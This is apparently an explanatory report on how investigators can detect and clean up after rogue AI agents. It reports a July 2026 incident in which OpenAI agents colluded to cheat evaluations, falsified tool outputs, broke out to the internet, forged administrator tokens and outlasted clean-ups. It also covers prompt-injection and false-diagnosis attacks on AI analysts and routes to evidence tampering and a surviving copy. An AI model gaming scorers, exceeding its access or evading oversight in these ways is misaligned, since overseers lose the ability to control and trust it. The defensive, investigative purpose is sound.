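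Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested a related attack on AI agents that maintain a company's computer systems. After an alert, such an agent reads the telemetry, diagnoses the problem and proposes or carries out a repair. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the agent and could use only the application's public interface. It caused errors that the application logged along with text the attacker had supplied. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair, such as returning a program to an old version with a known security flaw. The errors also set off the alert that started the agent.

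Pasquini and colleagues ran five trials of each of the 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 96 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, an average of 90 per cent. Another language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. Both OpenAI models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

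The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections three times each, in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In more than half of these runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. The false diagnosis probably worked better because it looked like information about the fault the agent was supposed to fix. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) reports that a similar deception, with no explicit injected instruction, succeeded in 97.8 per cent of its experiments on AI agents that carry out hacking tasks.

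The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to its report. This correct detail, which outsiders couldn't easily know, might lead a reviewer to trust the rest of the report more. The reviewer would do better to check the log entry behind the diagnosis, which in this run had repair advice where a username should have been.

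The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, relies on the regular structure of telemetry. Before the agent starts work, marked text is sent through every part of the application the operator can find, and the operator notes which log fields it appears in. A filter then replaces whatever outsiders put in those fields with a neutral label, such as "User 12", before the agent reads the entry. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that two errors involve the same user. People can still read the original text. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the filter on.

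The filter is less suited to investigating a rogue AI because it assumes an attacker outside the system. A rogue AI with administrator access could also falsify the fields the filter relies on. Investigators also can't remove everything the suspect wrote, because it makes up much of the evidence.

### Instructions in seized evidence

Forensic examiners routinely read material that a suspect wrote or arranged. To test how such material could affect an AI assistant, Breitinger and colleagues put notes on disk images and had small language models examine them. One image held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note describing the animals as triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. In a second demonstration, the model wrote a false report of a disk fault into the examiner's working folder. In a third, it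 contacted an outside server, which could have warned the suspect. The model had considered in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it complied anyway.

Each demonstration was a single run, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. In wider testing, the models often never opened the note, and larger models were misled by it less often. The second and third attacks also required the examiner to let the model write files or use the network. The researchers have not yet tested the larger commercial models that a well-funded investigation would probably use.

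Human review may not catch such attacks, because a person and a model can receive different content from the same file. Breitinger and colleagues call this a perception gap. White text on a white page is invisible to a person, but it appears in the text that software extracts for the model. The examiner could have looked at the rhinoceros photographs, but the models received every file as text. When the researchers gave two models a tool for viewing images, one detected that the note contradicted the photographs. They tested no other defence.

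### Why investigators use AI anyway

The outside investigators of the July 2026 incident had about 1,300 transcripts to review and six days at OpenAI. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length once would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of the actual transcripts were several times longer. Greenblatt and his colleagues write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

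Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators, often managing large trees of subagents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. This work used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At first, the model's filters against hacking-related requests hindered the analysis, so OpenAI provided access without them.

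The investigators therefore depended on the company they were investigating for both their evidence and their main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was also under investigation, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the material was hard for people too, and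 until their third visit the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", an agent's name, was a phase of a project on the message board.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One, for example, didn't clearly describe a disguised malicious code change as deceptive. Reading more transcripts may partly average out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias the analysts share. The investigators worry that the anecdotes the analysts chose may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

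This bias could affect some findings more than others. Anyone can check a falsified tool call by comparing the recorded command with its output. But the finding that agents were trying to fool a scorer, not people, depends on interpreting their reasoning, and AI analysts did much of the selecting and summarising. That finding may well be right, but it deserves less confidence than the findings about falsified tool calls.

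The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lies, and ordinary unreliability is enough to explain the known mistakes, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. AI agents are known to lie sometimes, and other copies of this model had cooperated in activity they knew was unwanted. Greenblatt and his colleagues add that reading the transcripts could have made the AI analysts more likely to think of colluding with other agents. This could happen even if no one had planted text for them to read.

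### Making AI analysis more reliable

Software can mark evidence as untrusted before a model reads it, to help the model separate evidence from instructions. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which marking reduced the success rate of prompt injection from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. An attacker who knows the marking scheme may be able to imitate it, however. Marking also does much less against false claims, because they don't rely on giving the model instructions. But false claims don't always mislead models. In a test by Thornton that the same paper cites, planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models.

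Restricting what the analyst can do is more dependable, but it addresses a narrower problem. A model that can't write files or reach the network can't corrupt the examiner's notes or warn a suspect, whatever it reads, but it can still come to the wrong conclusion.

Investigators can also ask different models the same question. The July investigators had a second analyst review the disguised code change, but both analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the second review added little independence. A model from another developer would at least not be judging copies of itself, though OpenAI might be reluctant to give a competitor's model unredacted transcripts. Different models can still share a weakness. Goyal and colleagues fooled three detectors of different designs at once by combining two kinds of camouflage.

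Spot checks by people don't depend on any model's honesty, but they are slow. Suppose the analysts badly misread 13 of the 1,300 transcripts. A person who reread 100 at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the 13, but at 50 hours each, this would take 5,000 hours. People therefore have to check particular claims, such as who wrote a given message. Such checks can establish that an action took place, but not that a summary of a long episode is fair.

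Such checks are easier when the analysis leaves a good record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in four logged stages, so people can find the stage that went wrong and rerun the work from there with a correction.

People should also draw any random sample that an investigation relies on. The copy of the message board came with about 18.8 million other entries, and the investigators estimated what these contained from a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol had selected. A deceptive model could have left out incriminating entries. A person could have drawn the sample with a random number generator instead.

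Investigators can use planted test cases to estimate how many falsified transcripts their analysts miss. They could add 50 transcripts with known false tool calls to a working copy of the evidence and count how many the analysts found. If they found 40, the detection rate would be about 80 per cent, and the 96 falsified transcripts found in the July set would suggest a true total of about 120. With only 50 test cases, the plausible range would be roughly 108 to 143. The July investigators knew their search had missed several falsifications, but they had no planted set from which to calculate a rate. Breitinger and colleagues propose a similar test for prompt injection, in which examiners, before processing any real evidence, plant a test instruction and see whether the system obeys it.

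The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted cases are easier to spot than the real ones. Investigators also have to keep a list of the planted cases, or someone may later mistake an invented transcript for evidence. A deceptive analyst might recognise the planted cases and report those correctly while hiding real ones. Investigators can make the planted cases harder to recognise by building them from genuine transcripts that the analyst hasn't seen and changing only a few entries in each.

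## What automation adds and where it fails

A skilled human intruder with the same access could do everything described so far. An AI system might do it faster, on more kinds of record, and with fewer mistakes. These differences of degree matter because people who tamper with evidence tend to run out of time, overlook records they don't know about, and contradict themselves.

*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), the extended version of Vanini and colleagues' study of student forgers, distinguishes dead tampering from live tampering. In dead tampering, the forger works on a copy of a disk and controls every bit of it. In live tampering, the system is running and records the tampering as it happens. Real intruders mostly have to tamper live, often remotely and in a hurry, and a rogue AI usually would too.

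Only ten of the 17 students who started the study completed the tampering task. They behaved as if they had a fixed amount of effort to give, and used it on the records that were easiest to change. Automation would let an intruder put in much more effort.

### A race against the log collector

Speed helps an intruder who wants to change a log entry before it leaves the machine. Suppose a server sends new log entries to a central store every five minutes, and an entry is equally likely to be written at any point in that interval. An intruder who needs two minutes to find and change the entry will finish in time in 60 per cent of cases, while an agent that needs one second will do so in 99.7 per cent. If the server sends each entry within a tenth of a second, both will be too late, so prompt export removes most of the agent's advantage.

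The intruder also can't start until it has administrator access. If getting that access takes 20 minutes, the server has already sent at least the first 15 minutes of entries.

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress on the July attack, in which the agents went from one compromised machine at Hugging Face to full administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. He calls this speed "a massive shift in offensive capabilities". The attack was quick for an intrusion of its size, but a server that forwarded its log every five minutes would still have exported nearly all of it before the attack ended.

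*Exploring Agentic AI in Anti-Forensics*, a 2026 workshop presentation from the University of Salford by Ofeimun, Orji and colleagues, reports that an autonomous agent tampered with evidence in under a second. It also reports that monitoring at intervals missed the tampering, while continuous recording in the operating system's kernel caught it. An ordinary script can run just as quickly, so an AI would probably save more time beforehand, by working out which records to change. That might take a person hours on an unfamiliar system.

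### Knowing where the records are

Few people know all the record formats involved in a large intrusion. Someone who understands Windows file systems may know little about cloud billing or software repository logs. A language model has learned from public documentation on most of these formats, and it can quickly read any other documentation it finds.

A little evidence suggests that knowledge and persistence help forgers. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which students tried to remove traces of web browsing from a disk. Students with better grades in an earlier forensics course, or with higher motivation, tended to succeed more often. The sample was only 23 students, and the instructions confused some of them.

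The July agents learned an unfamiliar system quickly. By Greenblatt's estimated times, they took about 33 hours to get from the first widely shared method of falsifying tool outputs, which could only add false text, to one that replaced the output entirely. They ran many attempts at once, and some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. Greenblatt and his colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's results alone.

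But an agent can know every field in a firewall log without knowing that the company keeps a second copy of the log. The July agents were badly wrong about their surroundings. Besides trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist, some hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be hosting the programs they had to break into, and found no sign of it. They also tried to predict when their containers would next restart. One agent based a forecast on the gap between two earlier waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no restarts came at the predicted time.

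Mistakes of this kind help investigators, because an agent won't try to alter a record it doesn't know about. But the advantage may not last if the company describes its logging in documents the agent can read.

### Keeping twenty records consistent

Suppose an agent has to alter 20 records to support a false story, and each alteration has a 95 per cent chance of introducing no contradiction. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Raising the chance for each record to 99 per cent raises the overall chance to about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest gain in accuracy on each record could make the whole forgery much more likely to succeed.

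| Records to alter | 95% success on each | 99% success on each | 99.9% success on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

An agent's chance of making no mistakes depends as much on how many records it leaves as on how accurate it is. If it does ten times as much, it leaves roughly ten times as many records and needs about a tenth of the error rate to have the same chance.

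Independence here means that a mistake in one record makes mistakes in the others no more likely. Real mistakes often share a cause. An agent that misreads a server's time zone, for example, might write all 20 times an hour wrong. If that misunderstanding accounts for the entire 5 per cent risk, there is a 95 per cent chance that every record is right and a 5 per cent chance that every record is wrong. The average number of wrong records is still one, the same as with independent mistakes, but a perfect forgery is more likely and a failed one is much worse. Investigators may still need an outside record to notice the failure, because the 20 wrong times will be consistent with one another.

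The calculation also covers only records the agent can reach. If a 21st record contradicts the story and is on a machine the agent can't access, the chance of a fully consistent story is zero, however well the agent does with the other 20.

A contradiction exposes the forger only if someone notices it. If investigators notice each contradiction only half the time, the forger with 95 per cent accuracy gets all 20 alterations past them about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if they notice every contradiction. AI tools could help investigators compare more records and notice more of the contradictions.

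### Tampering that needs more tampering

Vanini and colleagues call a contradiction within the altered evidence a first-order trace. They call a trace of the tampering itself, such as a record that a forgery tool ran, a second-order trace. A thorough forger has to deal with both, and removing a second-order trace may create another.

Suppose that every two alterations leave one new trace that also needs altering. The original 20 records then lead to 10 more alterations, then 5, and so on, for a total of about 40. A fast agent can make that many, but if it gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of making no mistakes is 67 per cent, down from 82 per cent for the original 20. If every alteration leaves one new trace, the work never ends, however fast the agent is.

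### How well human forgers did

Schneider, Düsel and colleagues compared seven experiments in which students forged complete copies, or images, of a computer's disk or memory. Other students or professionals then had to tell the forgeries from genuine images. In six of the experiments, the forgers had full control over the image. The table counts judgements rather than images because several teams of professionals could examine the same image.

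| What the forgers did | Who judged | Forgeries recognised | Genuine images called forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added web browsing to a disk image | Students | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Added a network connection to a memory image | Students | 8 of 10 | 0 of 12 |
| Added a network connection to a memory image | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 8 of 92 |
| Removed web browsing from a disk image | Students | 20 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
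| Removed web browsing, with clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Removed web browsing, with clearer instructions | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 17 of 47 |

The judges recognised most forgeries, mainly by looking for inconsistencies. They recognised 83 per cent of those with added evidence but only 69 per cent of those with evidence removed. The last row lowers the second figure, but it is the least reliable row because those professionals were competing against the clock and some guessed. They also called 36 per cent of the genuine images forged.

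In the seventh experiment, by Freiling and Hösch, the forgers could change the disk only with a script they had written. The judges classified all six disk images correctly, and the scripted forgeries were easier to detect than the manual ones. So automation doesn't necessarily make a forgery more convincing. But six images is a very small sample, and an AI agent can adapt to what it finds, unlike a simple script.

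More work didn't reliably produce a better forgery. *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) reports that students took almost twice as long, on average, to forge a memory image as it had taken to forge a disk image in an earlier study. Judges tended to need less time to analyse the memory forgeries that had taken the most work, possibly because some of the forgers' actions left traces of their own. None of these students had worked on memory forensics before, so the results may not apply to an expert, human or AI.

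### Evidence from failed experiments

The July agents left a lot of evidence by trying things that didn't work. On 9 July, for example, one agent agreed to try to force its container to restart, which other agents hoped would help them cheat. It announced the test on the message board and promised to report back, but never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, concluded that it was permanently lost, and told everyone not to repeat the test. The lost agent's transcript ends right after the test. An investigator can compare the announcement, the warnings and the end of the transcript, none of which the agent was still there to change.

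When a restart wiped part of an agent's transcript, it also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. Two of the 100 messages that Greenblatt and his colleagues traced came from a stretch that one agent had lost this way, and that agent later reasoned about finding messages it had written but didn't remember sending. An agent that loses its memory along with its transcript needs notes stored elsewhere to carry on. Some of the July agents backed up their notes on the board, where investigators could read them.

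The agents also wrote down their plans before acting, and a monitor that checks such plans can give a warning earlier than a log of completed actions. SC Media UK quotes OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and the system was not running at the time.

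### Why working together leaves records

Cooperating agents need to exchange messages to find one another, hand over work and avoid getting in each other's way. Investigators may be able to read those messages too. If one agent posts a message on a shared board and 10 others read it, the message could appear in 11 transcripts as well as on the board. Removing every copy would then mean altering 12 records, most of them belonging to other agents.

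Many of the habits that made the July message board useful to the agents also helped investigators. The agents began their messages with the same two letters so that the messages would appear first in a long listing. This let Greenblatt and his colleagues pick out about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, from roughly 20 million. Agents generally kept the same name, which helped the investigators connect messages with transcripts. They also shared their methods as files, of which the investigators identified at least 5,855 and decoded 4,489. One agent created a log that OpenAI had not requested by setting up regular automatic messages to show when its container restarted.

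Heavy traffic can expose agents. In late June, before the main board existed, agents were leaving messages on the same package server. On 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the agents' earlier messages. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

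### What a more careful system might leave

The July agents left so much evidence partly because they weren't trying to hide from people and partly because they needed one another. A more capable system might do the same work alone, without a message board and with fewer failed attempts. It might also keep its plans out of any reasoning that people can read.

Two agents showed small signs of caution even in July. One considered keeping a method off the board until it had used it, because a rush of other agents might lead someone to fix the flaw. Another had prepared a script to report on the scorer after it submitted its answer, but deleted the script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Neither agent was mainly worried about an investigation, but an agent that was could weigh the risk of exposure in the same way.

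However, caution has drawbacks for the agent. If it doesn't tamper with a record because someone might notice the attempt, the original record stays in place. If it stops talking to other agents, it loses their help, which was considerable in July.

Known cases are also a biased sample, because investigators can study only incidents that left enough evidence for someone to notice. The July record is good evidence that these models produced a great many traces when working in a large group, but much weaker evidence about a single system that expected an investigation. Investigators would have to rely less on such a system's mistakes and more on records it couldn't avoid creating, such as a firewall's count of the data leaving the network.

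## How a surviving copy can outlast a clean-up that looks complete

Responders eventually have to decide whether any of the intruder is left. This is difficult with a rogue AI because it can return using things that contain no part of the model, such as a password or a rented account.

### What responders have to remove

| What remains | How the AI could return | Where responders can look |
|---|---|---|
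| Running copy | It never stopped | Lists of running programs, memory, chip use |
| Stored weights | Someone, or another program, loads them again | Disks, backups, storage accounts |
| Credentials | Another copy, or a different AI, logs in with them | Lists of active accounts, keys and access tokens |
| Scheduled restart | A program starts at a set time or when a machine reboots | Job schedulers, start-up settings |
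| Outside account | It holds files, keys or rented machines beyond the company's control | Outgoing traffic, bills, other companies' logs |

Credentials can keep working after a clean-up. When someone logs in, a server often issues an access token, which works without the password until it expires. On 9 July 2026, agents obtained tokens from OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year. A clean-up that deleted accounts but did not revoke the tokens could have left them working until July 2027.

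A scheduled restart may come from the company's own systems. Many companies use software that automatically replaces any job that stops, so responders who shut down a rogue agent may find a new one running a minute later. When OpenAI began stopping its cybersecurity tests on 19 July, it also started disabling the test itself, and by the next day nobody could launch it.

Responders may want to keep the weights because investigators may need to test the model. OpenAI moved the saved versions of the models involved to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This is a reasonable compromise, but the company still has to guard the stored versions.

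### How missing records shorten the search

Responders usually decide where to search by following records from one machine to the next. Suppose an AI agent moves from server A to servers B and C, and then from B to six more. With complete records, responders have nine servers to search. If the record of B's outgoing connections is missing, they have only three, and nothing on their list suggests that six are missing.

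Investigators thoroughly search the three servers they know were affected and find nothing. They may then report that they checked every affected server, when they checked only the ones they knew about. If the company has 400 servers, "we searched three of 400" gives a much better idea of what a clean result means. A record that falsely marks a running server as retired has a similar effect, because it removes that server from the list of servers.

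Responders can avoid some of this by starting from a list that doesn't depend on the intruder's trail, such as every machine the company pays for. They can also ask other victims what they found. In July, OpenAI's analysts identified an outside storage account the agents had been using, which Hugging Face had also found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. Neither company had to rely only on records from machines the agents had controlled.

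### OpenAI's clean-ups in July 2026

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

After the server failed on 4 July, responders found an unauthorized permanent account and add-ons that let agents run commands on it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the known flaw blocked and without the shared password that agents had exploited. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

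OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the public internet again. They had found a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The agents didn't depend on anything left on the old server. OpenAI was still running agents on the same research model, giving them the same kind of task and letting them use a package server. The model had also been in training while earlier agents were using the message board and reaching the internet, so it may have learned to look for such routes, and rebuilding the server would not remove anything it had learned.

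OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. On-call staff had traced it nine days earlier, so a record already existed.

On 13 July, agents stole the signing key that the package server used to approve access tokens, and forged an administrator token. OpenAI discovered this only after an alert on 19 July, so it had not cleaned up between the theft and a second forgery on 19 July. In the second case, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in, along with what they needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. They used these to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

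The second group could do this even if none of the first group's agents were still running. OpenAI notes that agents that can make new administrator tokens don't need to keep a program installed on the server. Responders who searched only for malware and running agents could therefore have found nothing and still left the server open.

OpenAI's next clean-up was much larger. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster of machines. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights, and staff had reported that every workload using the main research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

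On 29 July OpenAI shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic" but doesn't say how the earlier count missed it or whether it had done anything harmful. A search that starts with the busiest workloads could easily miss a checkpoint that hardly anyone uses.

OpenAI does not attribute any of these failures to deliberate hiding. Hiding remains possible, but each failure has a more ordinary explanation: a new flaw on 8 July, an undiscovered theft before 19 July and probably an incomplete inventory on 29 July. Only the checkpoint was a surviving copy of the model, left after staff had reported the whole family shut down. If a company can accidentally overlook one of its own models for six days, a model that was hiding would probably be even harder to find.

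### Devices that passed the check

Responders to intrusions by humans have had similar trouble with devices that looked clean. Ivanti sells gateways that let employees connect to a company's network from outside, and it supplied a tool to check their files for unexpected changes. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* that intruders could hide such changes from the tool.

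CISA found intruders' remote-control files on gateways where the tool had reported no mismatches. Intruders had also overwritten files and changed timestamps to make gateways look clean again. CISA said relying on the tool could create "a false sense of security".

CISA also found in its laboratory that an intruder might keep administrator access after a factory reset, which is supposed to restore a device's original software. CISA says its incident responders had seen intruders use the same techniques its researchers used to gain lasting administrator access and get past the checking tool. Ivanti "sharply disagreed" with the assessment, according to CyberScoop. SC Media's *CISA warns of root persistence in hacked Ivanti devices* reports Ivanti's argument that remote attackers would lose their connection to the gateway. Ivanti had also updated the version of the tool that runs from outside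 the gateway.

If a device's software can change the tool that checks it, an intruder who controls the software may also control what the tool reports. This more general point from CISA doesn't depend on the laboratory result. CISA advised buying devices that customers can restore from trusted media. Otherwise, it said, customers may have to return a device to the manufacturer to re-establish trust in it. Proving that a device has been properly erased is a separate problem that requires hardware support.

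Barracuda, another security company, went further and told customers to replace compromised Email Security Gateways, its devices for scanning incoming email. Suspected Chinese spies had been breaking into them since October 2022, and Barracuda discovered the attack on 19 May 2023. It sent out a patch the next day, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

*Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) reports that the intruders reacted almost immediately, changing their malware on 21 and 22 May to stop the repairs from working. From 22 to 24 May they were very active against victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace every compromised gateway, patched or not.

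The FBI and Barracuda disagreed about whether the patch fixed the flaw. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) said in August that the patches were ineffective and that active intrusions were continuing. Barracuda's security chief told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the flaw, and neither Barracuda nor Mandiant had seen anyone exploit it successfully since 20 May. Even a patch that blocked every new break-in could leave existing intruders in place.

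The FBI also warned that the intruders' counter-forensic techniques made it hard to detect a compromise by scanning only the gateway. One piece of malware that Larsen and colleagues examined could hide other malware from the gateway's list of running programs. The FBI therefore told customers to search their network logs for connections to the intruders' servers. It also told them to replace any passwords and certificates that had been on the gateway, since a new gateway wouldn't stop an intruder who had already stolen them.

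According to SC Media, only about 5 per cent of Barracuda's gateways worldwide were compromised, which probably made replacing them more practical. But SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* reports that the group had given itself extra ways back into selected targets in preparation for a clean-up. A clean-up that works on most machines may therefore fail on the few that the intruder most wants to keep.

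Barracuda's experience also suggests that a gradual clean-up warns the intruder. The human intruders needed a day or two to change their malware, but an AI agent might need only minutes. Finding as many footholds as possible and then removing them all at once would be safer, though the intruder can do more harm during the search.

### What a clean search is worth

Responders can estimate how much a clean search should reassure them if they have a rough idea of how often it would miss a surviving instance. As an example with invented numbers, suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that an instance survives, and that their search would find it 90 per cent of the time and never report a survivor that isn't there.

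Out of 1,000 clean-ups like this one, 300 would leave a surviving copy and 700 would not. The search would find the copy in 270 of those 300 cases and miss it in 30. Investigators would therefore get a clean result 730 times, and in 30 of those cases a copy would still exist. After a clean search, the chance that a copy has survived is 30 out of 730, or about 4 per cent.

Now suppose the AI has hidden its survivors and altered the records that would lead to them, so the search finds only 20 per cent. It would find 60 and miss 240. Of the 940 clean results, 240 would be wrong, or about 26 per cent. The responders would do the same work but learn little from a clean result, because their estimate would fall only from 30 per cent to 26.

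Investigators won't usually know whether the AI has hidden anything. If they think a surviving copy is as likely to be hidden as not, they should average the two detection rates, which gives 55 per cent. A search that finds nothing then leaves about a 16 per cent chance that a copy has survived. That may be too high to declare the incident over, even after the best possible search.

A natural response is to search again. Whether this helps depends on why the first search might have failed.

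| Search, starting from a 30% chance of a survivor | Chance after clean results |
|---|---|
| One search that finds 90% of survivors | 4.1% |
| The same search twice, missing the same places | 4.1% |
| Two independent searches that each find 90% | 0.4% |
| One search that finds 20% | 25.5% |
| Five independent searches that each find 20% | 12.3% |

A second analyst may well find a copy that the first missed because of tiredness, but everyone who works from the same server list will miss a copy on a server that isn't listed. Even after a hundred clean searches with this blind spot, there would still be a 4.1 per cent chance that a copy survives. Running the Ivanti tool daily would have had the same problem, since each scan could miss the same files.

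Responders therefore gain more from searching in a different way than from repeating the first search more carefully. Suppose the first search covered nine-tenths of the places where a copy could survive, and a second covers half of the rest. If the second search finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls from 4.1 to about 2.1 per cent, even though that search may involve far fewer machines.

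This calculation depends heavily on the detection rate, which responders have often never measured. They could measure it by having a colleague start several harmless models under accounts that aren't on the search list, much as investigators can test themselves with falsified transcripts. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check regularly whether its controls work. But a harmless test model won't try to hide, so the measured rate will probably overstate how often responders would find a rogue AI.

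### What a running model can't easily hide

A large model needs storage, memory, specialised chips, electricity and usually someone to pay for them. Responders can look for signs of these without relying on the model's own logs.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If the company's firewall counted only 50 gigabytes leaving the whole time the AI was active, the AI can't have sent the full weights out through it.

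If this kind of evidence lowers the estimated chance of a surviving copy from 30 to 5 per cent before the search, a clean result from even the poor search, which finds only 20 per cent of survivors, leaves a chance of about 4 per cent. A clean result from the good search left about the same chance when the starting estimate was 30 per cent. But responders have to count all the traffic. In July, agents reached the internet through the package server, so a count of direct connections from their containers would have missed that traffic. Even a complete count can't rule out a copy that never left the company.

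Weights on a disk can be recognisable even after someone renames or moves them. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) studied three common programs for running language models on an ordinary computer. He copied the disks of Windows and Linux virtual machines before and after installing each program, ran ten prompts and looked for changes. He also captured memory while the models ran.

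All three programs use weights files that begin with the same short marker, so an investigator can search a whole disk for it. The file also lists the model's design, parameter count and numerical precision. Searching for the marker could reveal a modified copy that a hash search would miss, because the marker stays the same when the weights change. Encryption would hide the marker while the file is in storage.

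The programs differed in what else they left behind. One kept every prompt and answer. Another kept a history of typed prompts but not the answers, and that history omitted requests sent by other software, which is how an AI agent would normally use a model. In one mode of the third program, Murtuza recovered no prompts from the disk, and only a memory capture might have revealed them. One program also kept folders of information about a model after someone deleted its weights, so an investigator could still learn that the model had been there.

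These results apply only partly to a rogue AI. Murtuza studied personal computers and excluded cloud systems and servers shared by several customers. He also assumed the suspect was not skilled at anti-forensics. Large models often run on different software, so investigators in a data centre would need to learn what traces that software leaves.

A computer has to load a model's weights into memory to run them, so memory use is a useful sign of a running copy even when the chips are mostly idle. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a terabyte of weights needs at least five chips, and in practice probably a server with eight. An intruder with administrator access could falsify the memory figures a server reports, so the system that manages the servers is a better source.

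Such a server might draw around 10 kilowatts when busy. A meter on that server would show this clearly, but it is only 0.01 per cent of the total in a data centre that uses 100 megawatts. Power readings are therefore much more useful for checking a known server than for finding an unknown one.

Someone also has to pay for the machine. Running eight chips continuously at $3 an hour each costs about $17,000 a month. If the AI uses a stolen cloud account, the charge will appear on the victim's bill. The victim may notice it within weeks, but may not connect it with an incident at an AI company. Responders can ask cloud providers to look for new customers with similar patterns of use, although many legitimate customers will also match.

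A copy that isn't running leaves few of these traces. A terabyte of stored weights uses no specialised chips and might cost about $20 a month to keep. CISA advised Ivanti's customers to assume that a skilled intruder could stay dormant for any length of time, and the same advice applies to a rogue AI. A month of normal power readings and bills is fairly good evidence that no large copy is running on the machines they cover, but hardly any evidence that nobody has stored one. Smaller models are also harder to find. Murtuza notes that some can run on computers with only 6 gigabytes of memory, so a much less capable system could survive without unusual hardware.

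### What July showed about self-replication

An AI self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself without human help. To do this outside its developer's systems, it would have to obtain its weights, move them, find a machine with enough memory, set up the software and keep the machine running.

The July agents took control of a container that another company's customer was renting, used a stolen outside account for storage and moved a 731-megabyte file to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines. These abilities could help an AI set up a copy of itself elsewhere, but a terabyte of weights is about 1,400 times larger than that file, and running a large model takes much more hardware than an ordinary container provides.

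OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent copying its own weights or starting a copy outside the company. It also doesn't cover whether the agents could have reached the weights from the machines they controlled. The incident is therefore evidence that agents could perform several of the steps, but not that they could complete the whole process.

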